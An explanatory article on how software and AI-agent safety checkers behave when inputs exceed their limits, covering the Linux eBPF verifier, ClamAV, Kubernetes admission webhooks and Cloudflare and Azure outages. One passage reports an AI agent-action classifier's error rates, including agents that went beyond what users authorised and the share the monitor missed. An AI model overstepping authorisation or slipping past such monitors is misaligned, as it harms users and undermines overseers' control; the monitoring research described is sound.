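# What safety checkers should do when an input is too large or complex to check, in software and AI agents

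## What happens when a safety checker reaches its limit

A safety checker is a program or model that examines an input, or an action that another program is about to take, and decides whether it is safe enough to proceed. Operating systems check code this way, mail servers check attachments, and companies that build AI agents (models that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf) now check the agents' actions. Every checker stops analysing at some limit, which may be on size, time, memory, nesting depth or text length. If an input exceeds the limit, the check ends without a decision. The operator can then refuse the input, let it through, ask a person to decide, or accept it under a narrower guarantee than a full check would have given.

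### Three checkers and their limits

Linux lets administrators load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware, through a mechanism called eBPF. It dates from kernel version 3.18 in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). A mistake in such a program could crash the whole machine, so a verifier examines each one before the kernel runs it. The verifier "descends all possible paths" and simulates every instruction, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20. The verifier then analyzes two cases separately, one with a value from 10 to 20 and the other with a value from 21 to 30.

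The verifier counts every instruction it inspects on every path, and since kernel version 5.2 it has stopped at one million. A loop that runs 100 times over 20 instructions, with a few branches inside, adds several thousand to the count. In *bpf*, the kernel change that raised the limit, Starovoitov (2019) justified the new limit on the grounds that a typical machine gets through a million instructions in a tenth of a second, whereas specially crafted programs had previously taken the verifier several seconds to check.

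ClamAV is a free malware scanner that searches files for known signs of malicious code and unpacks archives to search their contents. Its manual page, *clamscan(1)*, lists default limits of 100 MB for a file, 400 MB for an archive together with its contents, 17 levels of archives within archives, 10,000 files and two minutes. These limits protect the scanner against denial of service, an attempt to make a system unusable by overloading it. Without them, one hard-to-scan archive could occupy the scanner and delay everyone else's mail.

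The newest kind of checker reviews an AI agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without review. A classifier, itself a language model, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they take effect. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session can exceed that limit. Time and money also limit the classifier, so Anthropic has it reason at length only about actions that a quick first pass has flagged.

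### Why no checker can always answer

Bigger computers would raise these limits but could not remove them all. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem, and the result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "loops". Either prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

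Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to every question about what a program does, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program ever deletes the user's files. Someone could write a program that simulates another program and deletes the files only once the simulation ends. A checker that always answered the deletion question correctly would then reveal whether the simulated program ends, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

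Both theorems rule out a checker that always finishes and is always right, but a checker can still be right about a particular program, or about nearly all the programs people write. A checker's designer has to accept some wrong answers, accept some cases with no answer, or narrow the range of programs it takes. The Linux verifier is an example of the last approach. It at first rejected any program with a loop, and since Linux 5.3 it has accepted loops that it can check will end.

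That restriction solves the undecidability problem, but checking can still take a lot of computation. Twenty consecutive yes-or-no branches produce 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible paths, so a checker that followed each path separately would process more than a million instructions for a program only a few dozen instructions long. The Linux verifier avoids much of this work by skipping states equivalent to ones it has already checked, but large programs still reach the limit.

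It is less clear than it was how fast checking time must grow with the size of the problem. Many verification tools turn a question about a program into a logical formula and ask whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this takes exponential time in the worst case, but it is false, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains. The algorithm that refutes it, which OpenAI published on 26 October 2026, is still slower than polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Better algorithms may let a verifier finish checking more programs within its time limit, but no algorithm can solve the halting problem, however much time it has.

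### Three verdicts, two mistakes

A safety checker can judge an input safe, judge it unsafe, or fail to finish and give no verdict. The system using the checker can make a false block, which means refusing something harmless, or a miss, which means accepting something harmful. Anthropic measured both errors for its classifier. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The second sample is small because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice.

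A checker is sound if it never calls an unsafe input safe, according to a stated definition of safe. In eBPF, safety means freedom from programming errors that crash or hang the kernel, and does not extend to malicious attacks (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*). Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that refuses every input is sound. ClamAV does not claim to be sound. Its code for a successful scan means "No virus found", which does not guarantee that the file is safe.

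A "no verdict" result becomes a mistake only when somebody acts on it. Jia and colleagues collected 72 code changes in which developers had reworked eBPF programs to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that all the original programs were safe. In 27 cases, the program had exceeded the verifier's limits, and the developers had to break it up or simplify it. Such rejections, they write, "have no implication on the safety" of the program. The kernel had treated "could not finish" as "unsafe", which caused a false block. Because the researchers searched for verifier trouble, 27 in 72 doesn't show how often ordinary programs hit the limit. A verifier can also finish its check and still reject a safe program. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because of unsafe operations on branches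 that can never run.

The kernel had little choice but to treat the verdict as a yes or a no, because it either loads a program or does not. Likewise, a mail server either delivers an attachment or withholds it. When the interface allows only yes or no, a programmer must decide in advance which one to use if the checker reaches no verdict. Failing closed means blocking the input or action in that case, and failing open means letting it proceed.

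ClamAV can report an incomplete scan as either clean or infected. It has exit codes for no virus (0), a virus (1) and an error (2), but by default it stops scanning an oversized file at the limit and marks it "OK". If an administrator switches on an alert, the scanner instead reports "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded FOUND", in the format it uses for malware, although according to the manual this "does not imply infection". In December 2025 a user posted a scan summary that read "Infected files: 1" when the scan had only reached a limit. He believed it was the time limit, but the message was about the size limit. Snyder, a ClamAV developer, replied in *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV* that the behaviour was probably correct.

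Anthropic's classifier uses two passes, so the first doesn't have to make the final decision to block. The first pass answers only "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to lean towards blocking, but a "yes" just sends the action to a slower second pass. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both together. However, adding the second pass raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. A chain of checkers can postpone the decision in this way, but the last checker must still answer yes or no, even when it is unsure.

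### A 14 MB file and a 10 MB limit

Suppose a company's mail scanner has a 10 MB limit, and a supplier sends an employee a 14 MB document. The scanner cannot check the whole file. The mail system's next step determines what the employee learns.

If the system refuses a file that is too large to scan, it fails closed. The recipient knows that the document did not arrive and, if the notice is accurate, that its size was the reason. Neither she nor anyone else knows whether it was harmful. A notice reading "blocked by virus protection" would lead her to suspect the supplier without evidence. If the notice gives the real reason, she can ask for the document in two parts, although a scanner that clears both parts has still not checked the combined file. Developers of eBPF programs do much the same when they split one program into several that the verifier checks separately.

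If the system passes the file unscanned, it fails open. The recipient gets her document and, unless it is labeled as unscanned, will probably assume that the scanner cleared it, as it clears everything else in her inbox. Making scanning mandatory may not prevent this. According to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size*, the company's storage systems release files above the maximum size without a scan even when the administrator has made scanning mandatory.

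A third possibility is to scan the first 10 MB, find nothing and report "clean". This is silent truncation, which means checking only the part that fits within the limit and reporting the result as if it covered the whole. She now believes the whole file is clean, although the scanner never checked the last 4 MB, more than a quarter of it. When a system fails open, someone who reads its settings carefully could at least work out that large files go unchecked. With silent truncation, the report itself misleads anyone who relies on it. A partial check doesn't mislead in this way if the scanner discloses it. In *clamscan results*, a thread on the openSUSE forum, a user quotes a ClamAV warning that it was "only scanning 27262976 bytes" of a larger file. He did not know what to do about the warning, but he knew that part of the file had not been scanned.

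ClamAV can return "OK" for a file it skipped or an archive it only partly scanned. Under the default settings in *clamd.conf(5)*, it skips any single file above the size limit, and it unpacks and scans an archive only up to the total limit. The alert that would flag both cases is off by default.

The system could also hold the document and ask a person. If that person is the employee, she knows that the check did not finish and that the decision is hers, but she has no more information about the contents than the scanner had. An administrator can do better by running a longer check to get an actual verdict, as the team behind the British government's publishing platform does. Under the instructions in *local virus scanning with clamav*, a developer rescans a flagged file on their own machine with much higher limits. In one case, the team kept raising the permitted number of files until the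 warning disappeared.

Finally, the system could open the document in isolation, for instance in a disposable virtual machine with no access to her other files or the network. She could then read it without knowing whether it is harmful, because any harm should stay inside the isolated environment as long as the isolation holds. That protection ends when she copies the document to her own computer. Isolation also restricts what she can do with the document. Anthropic notes this limitation for its own agent, where any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

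### Failing closed and failing safe

Engineers have an older term, "fail-safe", which is easy to confuse with failing closed. A fail-safe device causes little or no harm to people, equipment or surroundings when it fails. A fail-secure device keeps intruders out when it fails. These goals can conflict, as in an electrically locked fire door. If the door unlocks when the power goes out, people can escape and firefighters can get in, but a thief can also walk in. If it stays locked, it protects the property but may trap someone.

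In some systems, the restrictive outcome of a failure is also the harmless one. When the cable on an old railway semaphore breaks, the arm returns to the danger position and trains stop. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent position. A checker that fails closed is fail-secure, but whether it is also fail-safe depends on what happens to people while the input waits, and the checker has no information about that. Computer security adds to the confusion over these terms, since the "fail-safe defaults" that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended in 1975 deny access unless a rule grants it, which is fail-secure behavior.

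### Limits, crashes and lost connections

A checker that reaches its limit is working as designed, and the result shows that the input is too large or complex for it to check. The same file will normally reach the same limit again, so retrying is mostly pointless, and the operator needs a higher limit, a smaller file or another kind of check. A crash is a fault in the checker, which the input may or may not have triggered. A lost connection is a network fault that gives no information about the file, so retrying is sensible.

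Software often handles all of these with the same few lines of code. The mail server sends the file to the scanner and waits. If the scanner answers, the server acts on the answer. If anything else happens, a general error handler delivers or rejects the message, depending on what a programmer chose when writing it. Such a handler is useful because it covers failures that nobody foresaw. It also saves programmers work, but it causes problems when they use it for failures that somebody did foresee.

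Some checkers' error reports make it hard to tell why a check failed. When data sent to ClamAV's background service exceeds the permitted length, the service closes the session, which a calling program can easily mistake for a network fault. A support article from Liferay, which makes software for company web portals, describes a case where the scanner replies that a file is too large but the portal receives only a general software exception. The remedy is to raise three separate limits. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections on Linux and found that 47% returned the same generic error code. In 44 of the 235 cases, the program's source was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. A caller that sees only the error code cannot tell these cases from real bugs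 in the program.

Sometimes the categories overlap in reality, not only in the code. A two-minute time limit can run out because the file is complicated or because the server is busy, and retrying is worthwhile only if the server was busy. A limit can also cause a crash, as in Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, when an oversized configuration file crashed the software that read it.

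## The case for refusing whatever was not fully checked

The main argument for failing closed is older than any of these checkers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for "fail-safe defaults", the principle that a system should deny access unless a rule grants it. First, a large system always contains some files and functions that nobody has thought about carefully, and closing those to everyone is safer than leaving them open. Second, denying access by default makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. An error in a list of people who may enter will often leave out somebody who belongs on it, and that person complains. The same error in a list of people to keep out admits an intruder, who does not complain, so the mistake can last for years.

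Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about who may use stored information and did not discuss checkers that run out of time, but their argument applies to such checkers if a verdict of "safe" counts as permission. An input that exceeds the limit has no such verdict, so the system refuses it. If the input was harmless, its owner notices the refusal and asks for a higher limit or a better checker. If the system accepts a harmful input, nobody complains until the harm appears.

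Experience with the Linux verifier fits this pattern. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) collects 72 code changes that developers made because the verifier had refused their programs. Ordinary use produces no such record of programs that the verifier wrongly accepts. People mostly find them by searching, for example with tools that feed the verifier random programs.

The argument depends on somebody noticing the refusal and recognizing it as a mistake. If a mail server drops a 14 MB document without telling anyone, it has failed closed, but nobody knows to complain, so the error stays hidden. Refusals can also be harmful in themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder counted "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, so by their definition an attacker who can provoke a refusal has already breached the system. They offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute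 rules.

In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that the principle tacitly assumes people use a system to obtain information. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she is no worse off than before. This no longer holds when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The controllers rebooted to restore it, failed, and kept rebooting until the heating shut down. Residents went through a freezing week before a manual disconnection fixed the problem. No checker refused anything there, but the case shows that an automatic response to failure can itself cause harm. Massacci also points out that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue calls for organizations to choose between failing open and failing closed but gives no guidance on how to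 choose.

When a kernel refuses to load a new program, Massacci's hidden assumption mostly holds, because the machine keeps running as before. But some eBPF programs are firewalls or security monitors, and if the verifier refuses one of those, the machine may run without protection.

### Failing open as a catalogued weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, has listed failing open as *CWE-636* since 2008. The entry, which cites Saltzer and Schroeder, covers products that respond to a failure by falling back to a state "less secure than other options that are available". The usual motive, according to MITRE, is to "fail functional" and so keep down administration and support costs. The fallback makes an attack easier and, at the least, gives administrators a false sense of security.

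The entry's worked example is a network switch, which keeps a table of which addresses belong to which port so that it can send each message only where it needs to go. An attacker can flood the switch with invented addresses until the table overflows. Some switches then send messages to every port, including the attacker's. Because the network still works, nobody has a reason to investigate. MITRE suggests capping the number of entries for each port, not shutting the switch down. An attacker can then fill only one port's share, while the others work normally.

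CWE-636 compares options only by how secure they are. Refusing everything would nearly always be more secure, so the definition can't be used to decide whether a particular refusal does more good than harm. The catalogue is also a poor guide to how often products fail open because, as MITRE noted in 2008, design flaws are hard to fix and are therefore rarely reported publicly.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that users extend with plugins, scans plugins before installing them. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a user could install an untrusted plugin even though the scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help classified the flaw under CWE-636 and rated the risk as low. Some other agents deny any action that their checker has not reviewed.

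Failing open is also covered by the best-known list of web security risks, the ten most serious risks to web applications, which the nonprofit foundation OWASP publishes about every four years. The latest list (OWASP, 2025) gives tenth place to a new category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in that category. They include CWE-636 (failing open), but also division by zero and error messages that reveal secrets, so the category is much broader than a rule about limits.

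Two of the other weaknesses are directly relevant to checkers. One is a missing default case, where a program handles the answers its author expected but has no instructions for any other answer, such as "no verdict". The other is a general handler that treats every error the same way.

Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) recommends failing closed and gives the example of a financial transaction. If an error occurs partway through, the software should undo the whole transaction and start again, because trying to repair it midway can create mistakes that nobody can reverse. Refusing does little harm here, since the customer still has the money and can try again. It does more harm when there is no earlier state to return to, or when the work cannot wait.

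### How the Linux verifier reaches a refusal

Suppose a developer writes an eBPF program that reads the first byte of each network packet and uses it as an index into a table of 100 entries. Before the kernel loads the program, the verifier checks its layout and rejects it if any instruction is unreachable. The verifier then simulates the program from the first instruction without a real packet, tracking what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) could contain at each instruction.

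When the program starts, register R1 holds a pointer, which is the memory address of a record that the kernel supplies. If the program copies R1 into R2, R2 is also a valid pointer. If the program adds R1 to itself, the result is not a valid pointer, according to the Linux kernel documentation, because the sum of two addresses is not a meaningful address. The verifier treats the result as a plain number and rejects the program if it later uses that number to access memory.

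The packet might be empty, so the program must compare the packet's start with its end before reading a byte. If the packet is empty, the program ends. On the other branch, the verifier records that at least one byte exists and permits the read. But a byte can have any value from 0 to 255 and the table has only 100 entries, so the verifier rejects the lookup. If the developer adds a test that the value is below 100, the verifier narrows the range on that branch to 0 to 99 and accepts the program, a result that holds for every possible packet.

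Each branch adds work, so the verifier merges paths where it can. *State Pruning*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025), explains this with a six-instruction program in which the second instruction can jump over the third. Following both paths separately means simulating nine instructions, six on the longer path and three more after the jump. Both paths meet at the fourth instruction, so the verifier saves a description of the registers when it first gets there. If the second path arrives with values that the description already covers, the verifier can skip the rest of that path. For example, it can do so if a register might have held anything from 0 to 255 on the first visit and holds exactly 7 on the second. If the visits came in the opposite order, the verifier would have to continue, because a check for 7 does not cover 8.

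Merging stops working when each branch leaves different values behind, and such programs can use up the verifier's budget of a million instructions. The kernel then refuses to load the program, with a log message that it is too large, even if the verifier has found nothing wrong so far. A partial check gives little assurance because any path the verifier did not reach could overwrite the kernel's memory.

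The verifier's inspection limit has grown about thirtyfold since 2014, when it was 32,768 instructions and a separate rule limited the program itself to 4,096. Developers raised the inspection limit in steps to 131,072, and Starovoitov's change in 2019 raised it to a million. The 4,096 limit still applies to users without administrative privileges, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023). A privileged user's program could in theory be a million instructions long, but only if it had no branches, and it would then have little practical use.

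Besides the million-instruction budget, the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* mentions limits on successive branches, nested function calls and the number of states saved for each instruction. A complex enough program can hit any of these limits, and the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. The maintainers promise that later kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted, but not the reverse, so a program that loads on the developer's new machine may fail on a customer's old one.

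### Kubernetes lets the operator choose

Kubernetes is a system for running software across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its API server handles every request to change the cluster. After the server confirms who sent a request and that the sender is allowed to make it, admission checks examine the content. A company might use one to reject any software that does not come from its own store.

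Some admission checks are webhooks, separate services that the API server contacts for a decision. The administrator sets a time limit of 1 to 30 seconds. If the call times out or fails for another reason, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the server rejects the request (`Fail`) or skips that webhook and continues (`Ignore`).

The default used to be `Ignore`, with a time limit of 30 seconds. The stable version of the webhook interface, released with Kubernetes 1.16 in September 2019, changed the default to `Fail` and the time limit to 10 seconds. Kubernetes 1.22 removed the older version in August 2021. The project's migration guide lists the new defaults but gives no reason for them. Under the old default, if a team left the setting alone, its security policy was not enforced whenever the webhook was down or too slow. Configurations already stored with `Ignore` kept that value,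 so upgrading alone did not fix the problem.

Since version 1.30, released in April 2024, administrators have also had a stable way to write policies as short expressions that the API server evaluates itself. The expression language has no open-ended loops, so every evaluation ends, but going through a long list can still take too long. The server therefore limits how much computation the expressions can use. The limit is one million units for a single expression, roughly a tenth of a second according to the Kubernetes source code, and ten million for all the expressions in a policy together. If evaluation exceeds a limit, it stops with an error and `failurePolicy` applies, which again defaults to `Fail`.

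Kubernetes can also refuse earlier. Developers can define their own types of data and attach validation rules to them. When a developer submits a rule, the API server estimates the most computation it could require. If the rule goes through a list with no maximum length, the server assumes a very long list, and the estimate may exceed the limit. If it does, the server refuses the rule itself and suggests that the developer declare a maximum length.

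This way, the refusal reaches the developer while they are writing the rule and can fix it. Users who later submit a list of 60 items where the maximum is 50 are still refused, but they get an exact reason and know what to change. The server now refuses the list under an ordinary length rule, which it can always check, rather than because it could not finish checking.

### What refusing costs

Most eBPF programs are small and never approach the limit, but larger projects do. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* gives the example of Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes clusters, whose developers regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

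When Starovoitov raised the verifier's limits, he described odd results of the older ones. Adding debugging statements could make the verifier accept a program, and removing code could make it reject one. Some applications kept reducing a constant that set how much work a program did until the kernel would load it, so users got whatever amount fit. Other developers split one program into a chain of up to 32. The verifier still checked each part for memory errors, but the chain could do far more work than the limit on a single program was meant to allow.

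A refusal that blocks urgent work also gives people a reason to switch the check off. In Kubernetes, a webhook can block its own repair, because it often runs as an ordinary program in the cluster it guards. If every copy crashes while `failurePolicy` is `Fail`, the API server calls the webhook before starting a replacement, receives no answer and refuses to start it. An administrator can still delete the webhook's configuration, because the server never sends changes to webhook settings through webhooks. The cluster then works again, but without the check until somebody restores it.

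The maintainers advise administrators to exempt the webhook's own part of the cluster in advance. For webhooks that modify requests, they suggest `Ignore` with a separate check of the final result. Requests then still go through when the webhook fails, and the separate check may catch what the webhook missed, though some requests will have taken effect by then.

Strict limits also let attackers stop other people's work. A person who exceeds the eBPF instruction budget blocks only their own program, but the danger is greater when many people depend on the same check. An attacker who sends a webhook enough demanding requests may slow it beyond its time limit, and with `Fail` the API server will then reject everyone's changes. Similarly, an attacker who can add comments to a shared document may push it over a scanner's size limit and make it unavailable to all its readers.

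MITRE's remedy for the network switch, a separate allowance for each sender, would help here as well, because an attacker could use up only one share. It would not help with the shared document, where the attacker's comments and the legitimate text are in the same file. Failing open would keep the document available but let the attacker use the comments to get malicious content past the scanner. Whether failing open or failing closed is worse depends on how much harm each mistake does and how often it happens.

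### The dispute over kernel verification

The strongest criticism of the Linux verifier is that developers bear these burdens without getting the promised safety. An eBPF program can call helper functions in the kernel, and the verifier checks these calls but not the helpers' own code. Jia, Sahu and colleagues argued in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) that kernel developers were adding helpers to get around the verifier's restrictions, and that verified programs could use helpers to violate all of its safety guarantees.

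The `bpf_loop` helper, added to Linux in 2022, illustrates the problem. It repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times without requiring the verifier to follow every repetition, so developers don't have to spend the instruction budget on long loops. But a program can nest one of these loops inside another, which allows about 70 trillion repetitions. At a billion a second, they would take nearly 20 hours. The verifier can accept this program even though part of its purpose is to prevent programs from hanging the kernel.

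The criticism shows that verified programs can break the guarantees, but it doesn't show that ordinary ones often do. It still matters to the case for refusal because a strict limit creates demand for exceptions. If developers meet that demand with code that bypasses the checker, the whole system may be less safe than people would expect from the limit.

Jia, Qin and colleagues built an alternative, Rex, that does not use the kernel's verifier. Developers write programs in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. Run-time checks cover properties the compiler cannot establish, such as whether a program will end. Like the verifier, the Rust compiler rejects some safe programs, but it can check each function separately, so its work does not multiply with the number of paths through the whole program. Its error messages also refer to the code the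 developer wrote, whereas the eBPF verifier examines the instructions compiled from that code.

To test the design, the Rex team rewrote BMC, a program that answers requests for cached data from inside the kernel. BMC's original developers had divided it into seven eBPF programs. The Rex version did not need that division, and the team reported no loss of performance. This is good evidence that a different checker can remove some of the burden. The drawback is that the kernel must trust the compiler, because it no longer inspects the programs it loads. With eBPF, the verifier checks the compiled program, so it can catch unsafe instructions produced by a compiler bug.

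Defenders of eBPF think the existing design works. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* describes it as "a mature and safe programming environment" and points to its wide adoption. Adoption is better evidence that developers find eBPF useful than that the verifier is sound, since an error that lets unsafe programs through could go unnoticed for a long time. On the rejected programs, the maintainers say in the Linux kernel documentation that the verifier is "steadily getting 'smarter'" and that "the limits are being removed". The larger budget and the acceptance of bounded loops support this claim.

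Both sides want programs checked before they are loaded, but they disagree about whether the kernel or the compiler should do the checking, and how much to leave until the program runs. The kernel maintainers' approach has its own drawback, because every improvement that lets the verifier accept more programs also makes the verifier more complicated. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

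## The case for letting work continue when a check cannot finish

When the Linux kernel refuses a program, the machine usually keeps running as before. But a mail server or web proxy exists to pass things on, so every refusal stops something that somebody is waiting for. Many people who run such services would rather fail open, which means letting an input through when a check cannot finish, even though the input may be unsafe. They argue that other checks will catch much of what one check skips, that nearly everything it skips is harmless, and that a check with the power to block traffic can bring down the whole service when it breaks.

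Suppose 1,000 messages a day exceed a mail scanner's size limit and one of them carries malware. If the scanner fails closed, it blocks that message and 999 harmless ones. If it fails open, and antivirus software on the recipients' computers catches nine in ten malicious files, about one harmful message gets through every ten days. Many companies would accept that. But this depends on the two checks being independent. If the antivirus software has the same size limit as the mail scanner, it skips the same files, and a harmful message gets through every day.

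The argument about breakdowns has the best evidence. Much of that evidence comes from two outages at Cloudflare, whose network filters requests to its customers' websites before passing them on.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management filter uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it seems to come from a person or a bot. Customers can write rules that block requests with bot-like scores. The model relies on a list of traits, called features, stored in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so the filter can keep up with new kinds of bot.

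In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file requested a table's columns without specifying which database to use. After the change, it returned columns from a second copy of the table as well as the first, so the file listed features more than once and doubled in size.

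The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, which made it faster and stopped its memory use from growing without bound. Only about 60 features were in use, but the faulty file contained more than 200. Prince does not explain how doubling made the list that long. The proxy's check on the number of features returned an error, but the next piece of code was written as if no error could occur, so the program crashed.

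The checker's own configuration exceeded the limit, while the web requests were no larger than usual. The failure therefore hit every request that depended on the bot filter, whatever the request contained.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy at the time. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked real visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing. The older proxy had in effect failed open, but because it gave unscored traffic a number that looked like a verdict, customers' rules failed closed without anyone having chosen that. A separate value for "not scored" would have let customers write a rule for unscored traffic.

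The engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped production of new files and then distributed an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Prince called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

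Other Cloudflare products failed in different ways that day. Its email filter lost access to a source of sender reputation data and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, showed most users an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. This was a serious nuisance, but few people who favor failing open would want a broken login check to admit everyone.

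Some customers responded to the outage by redirecting their websites around Cloudflare. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile sites seemed to have done so for about eight hours. They lost both the bot scores and Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters out common attacks and which some had probably come to depend on. Turner named no resulting break-in and was mainly urging companies to search their logs. Still, this is one of the better arguments for failing open, because if the bot filter had let traffic through unscored, those sites would have had no reason to drop their other protections.

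### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The second outage began with an attempt to check more of each request. A web application firewall reads the body of a request, such as the contents of a form, and looks for signs of an attack. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 KB of the body in a memory buffer. After the disclosure of a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare (2025) began raising the buffer size to 1 MB to protect more customers. The new size matched the default limit in Next.js, a framework based on React.

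Cloudflare made this change gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that updates every server within seconds.

The test rules were run by another rule, whose action was "execute". The engineers' kill switch skipped that rule as intended, but code in the older proxy still looked for the test rules' results, found none and stopped with an error. Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before, so the bug had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules returned errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed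 the change.

This outage came from raising a limit, and no customer's request was too large for the firewall. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) also attributes the failure to a logic error, but notes that the test tool had run into a limit of its own. The outage therefore gives no direct evidence about how to handle oversized inputs. It does support the broader complaint about checks that can block, since switching off a tool that no customer needed took down customers' websites. It also suggests that raising a limit isn't always an easy fix, because other programs may depend on the old one.

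### Going back to what last worked

Cloudflare said the same day that if a configuration file is corrupt or exceeds a limit, its system will log the error and then either return to settings known to work or let requests through unscored. It said customers of some services would probably be able to choose between failing open and failing closed. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a wider plan, "Fail Small", with a deadline at the end of March 2026. The plan identified two places where better handling could have contained the November failure. The code that read the faulty file could have fallen back on validated defaults, and if the bot filter still crashed, the proxy could have let requests through with "a passable classification".

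These fallbacks reduce protection by different amounts. With a last known good configuration, the filter keeps running on slightly old information. Cloudflare expected that, at worst, it would have lost the latest fine-tuning of its bot detection. Passing traffic unscored leaves the system without the filter until somebody repairs it.

In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its systems now use the last known good configuration where they can, which the company calls "fail stale". Where they can't, Cloudflare's teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Bot Management, for example, fails open. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages through a system called Snapstone, which monitors the effects of each change and automatically reverses it if it is harmful. An internal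 rule also forbids programmers from using the shortcut that crashed the proxy in November, except in tests and build scripts.

Cloudflare says the November change would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's prediction about its own network, but it is believable because, with the staged rollout, a bad file can no longer reach every server at once. In its May account, Cloudflare doesn't mention the choice for customers that it had called likely in December.

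A last known good configuration is only useful if it was actually good. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering and protecting websites, went down because of a faulty configuration. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that the service sends out each new configuration in stages, checks the health of the servers before moving to the next stage, and saves the configuration as the last known good one if the rollout succeeds. The faulty configuration passed every health check because the crash it caused came later, during a background cleanup step. By then, the configuration had reached the whole network and been saved as the last known good one.

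Microsoft has since made the servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, so that faults show up within ten seconds at each stage, and engineers can return to any earlier snapshot. The company also planned a "Food Taster" for every server, a separate process that carries no customer traffic and loads each new configuration before the server's other processes do. Because of the extra caution, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to spread worldwide after the outage, up from 5 to 10 minutes before it. Some of those changes are new firewall rules, so a customer under attack had to wait longer for protection. Microsoft expected to bring the time back down once it had the other safeguards in place.

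Recovery was slow in October 2025 partly because a crashed server took about four and a half hours to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations. Microsoft later set a target of restoring any or all of the service's sites within about ten minutes. The same fallback has since worked elsewhere in its network. *Azure status history* (2026) records that during a disruption on 30 September 2026, the gateways that link companies' private networks to Azure automatically restored their connections from their last known good configurations.

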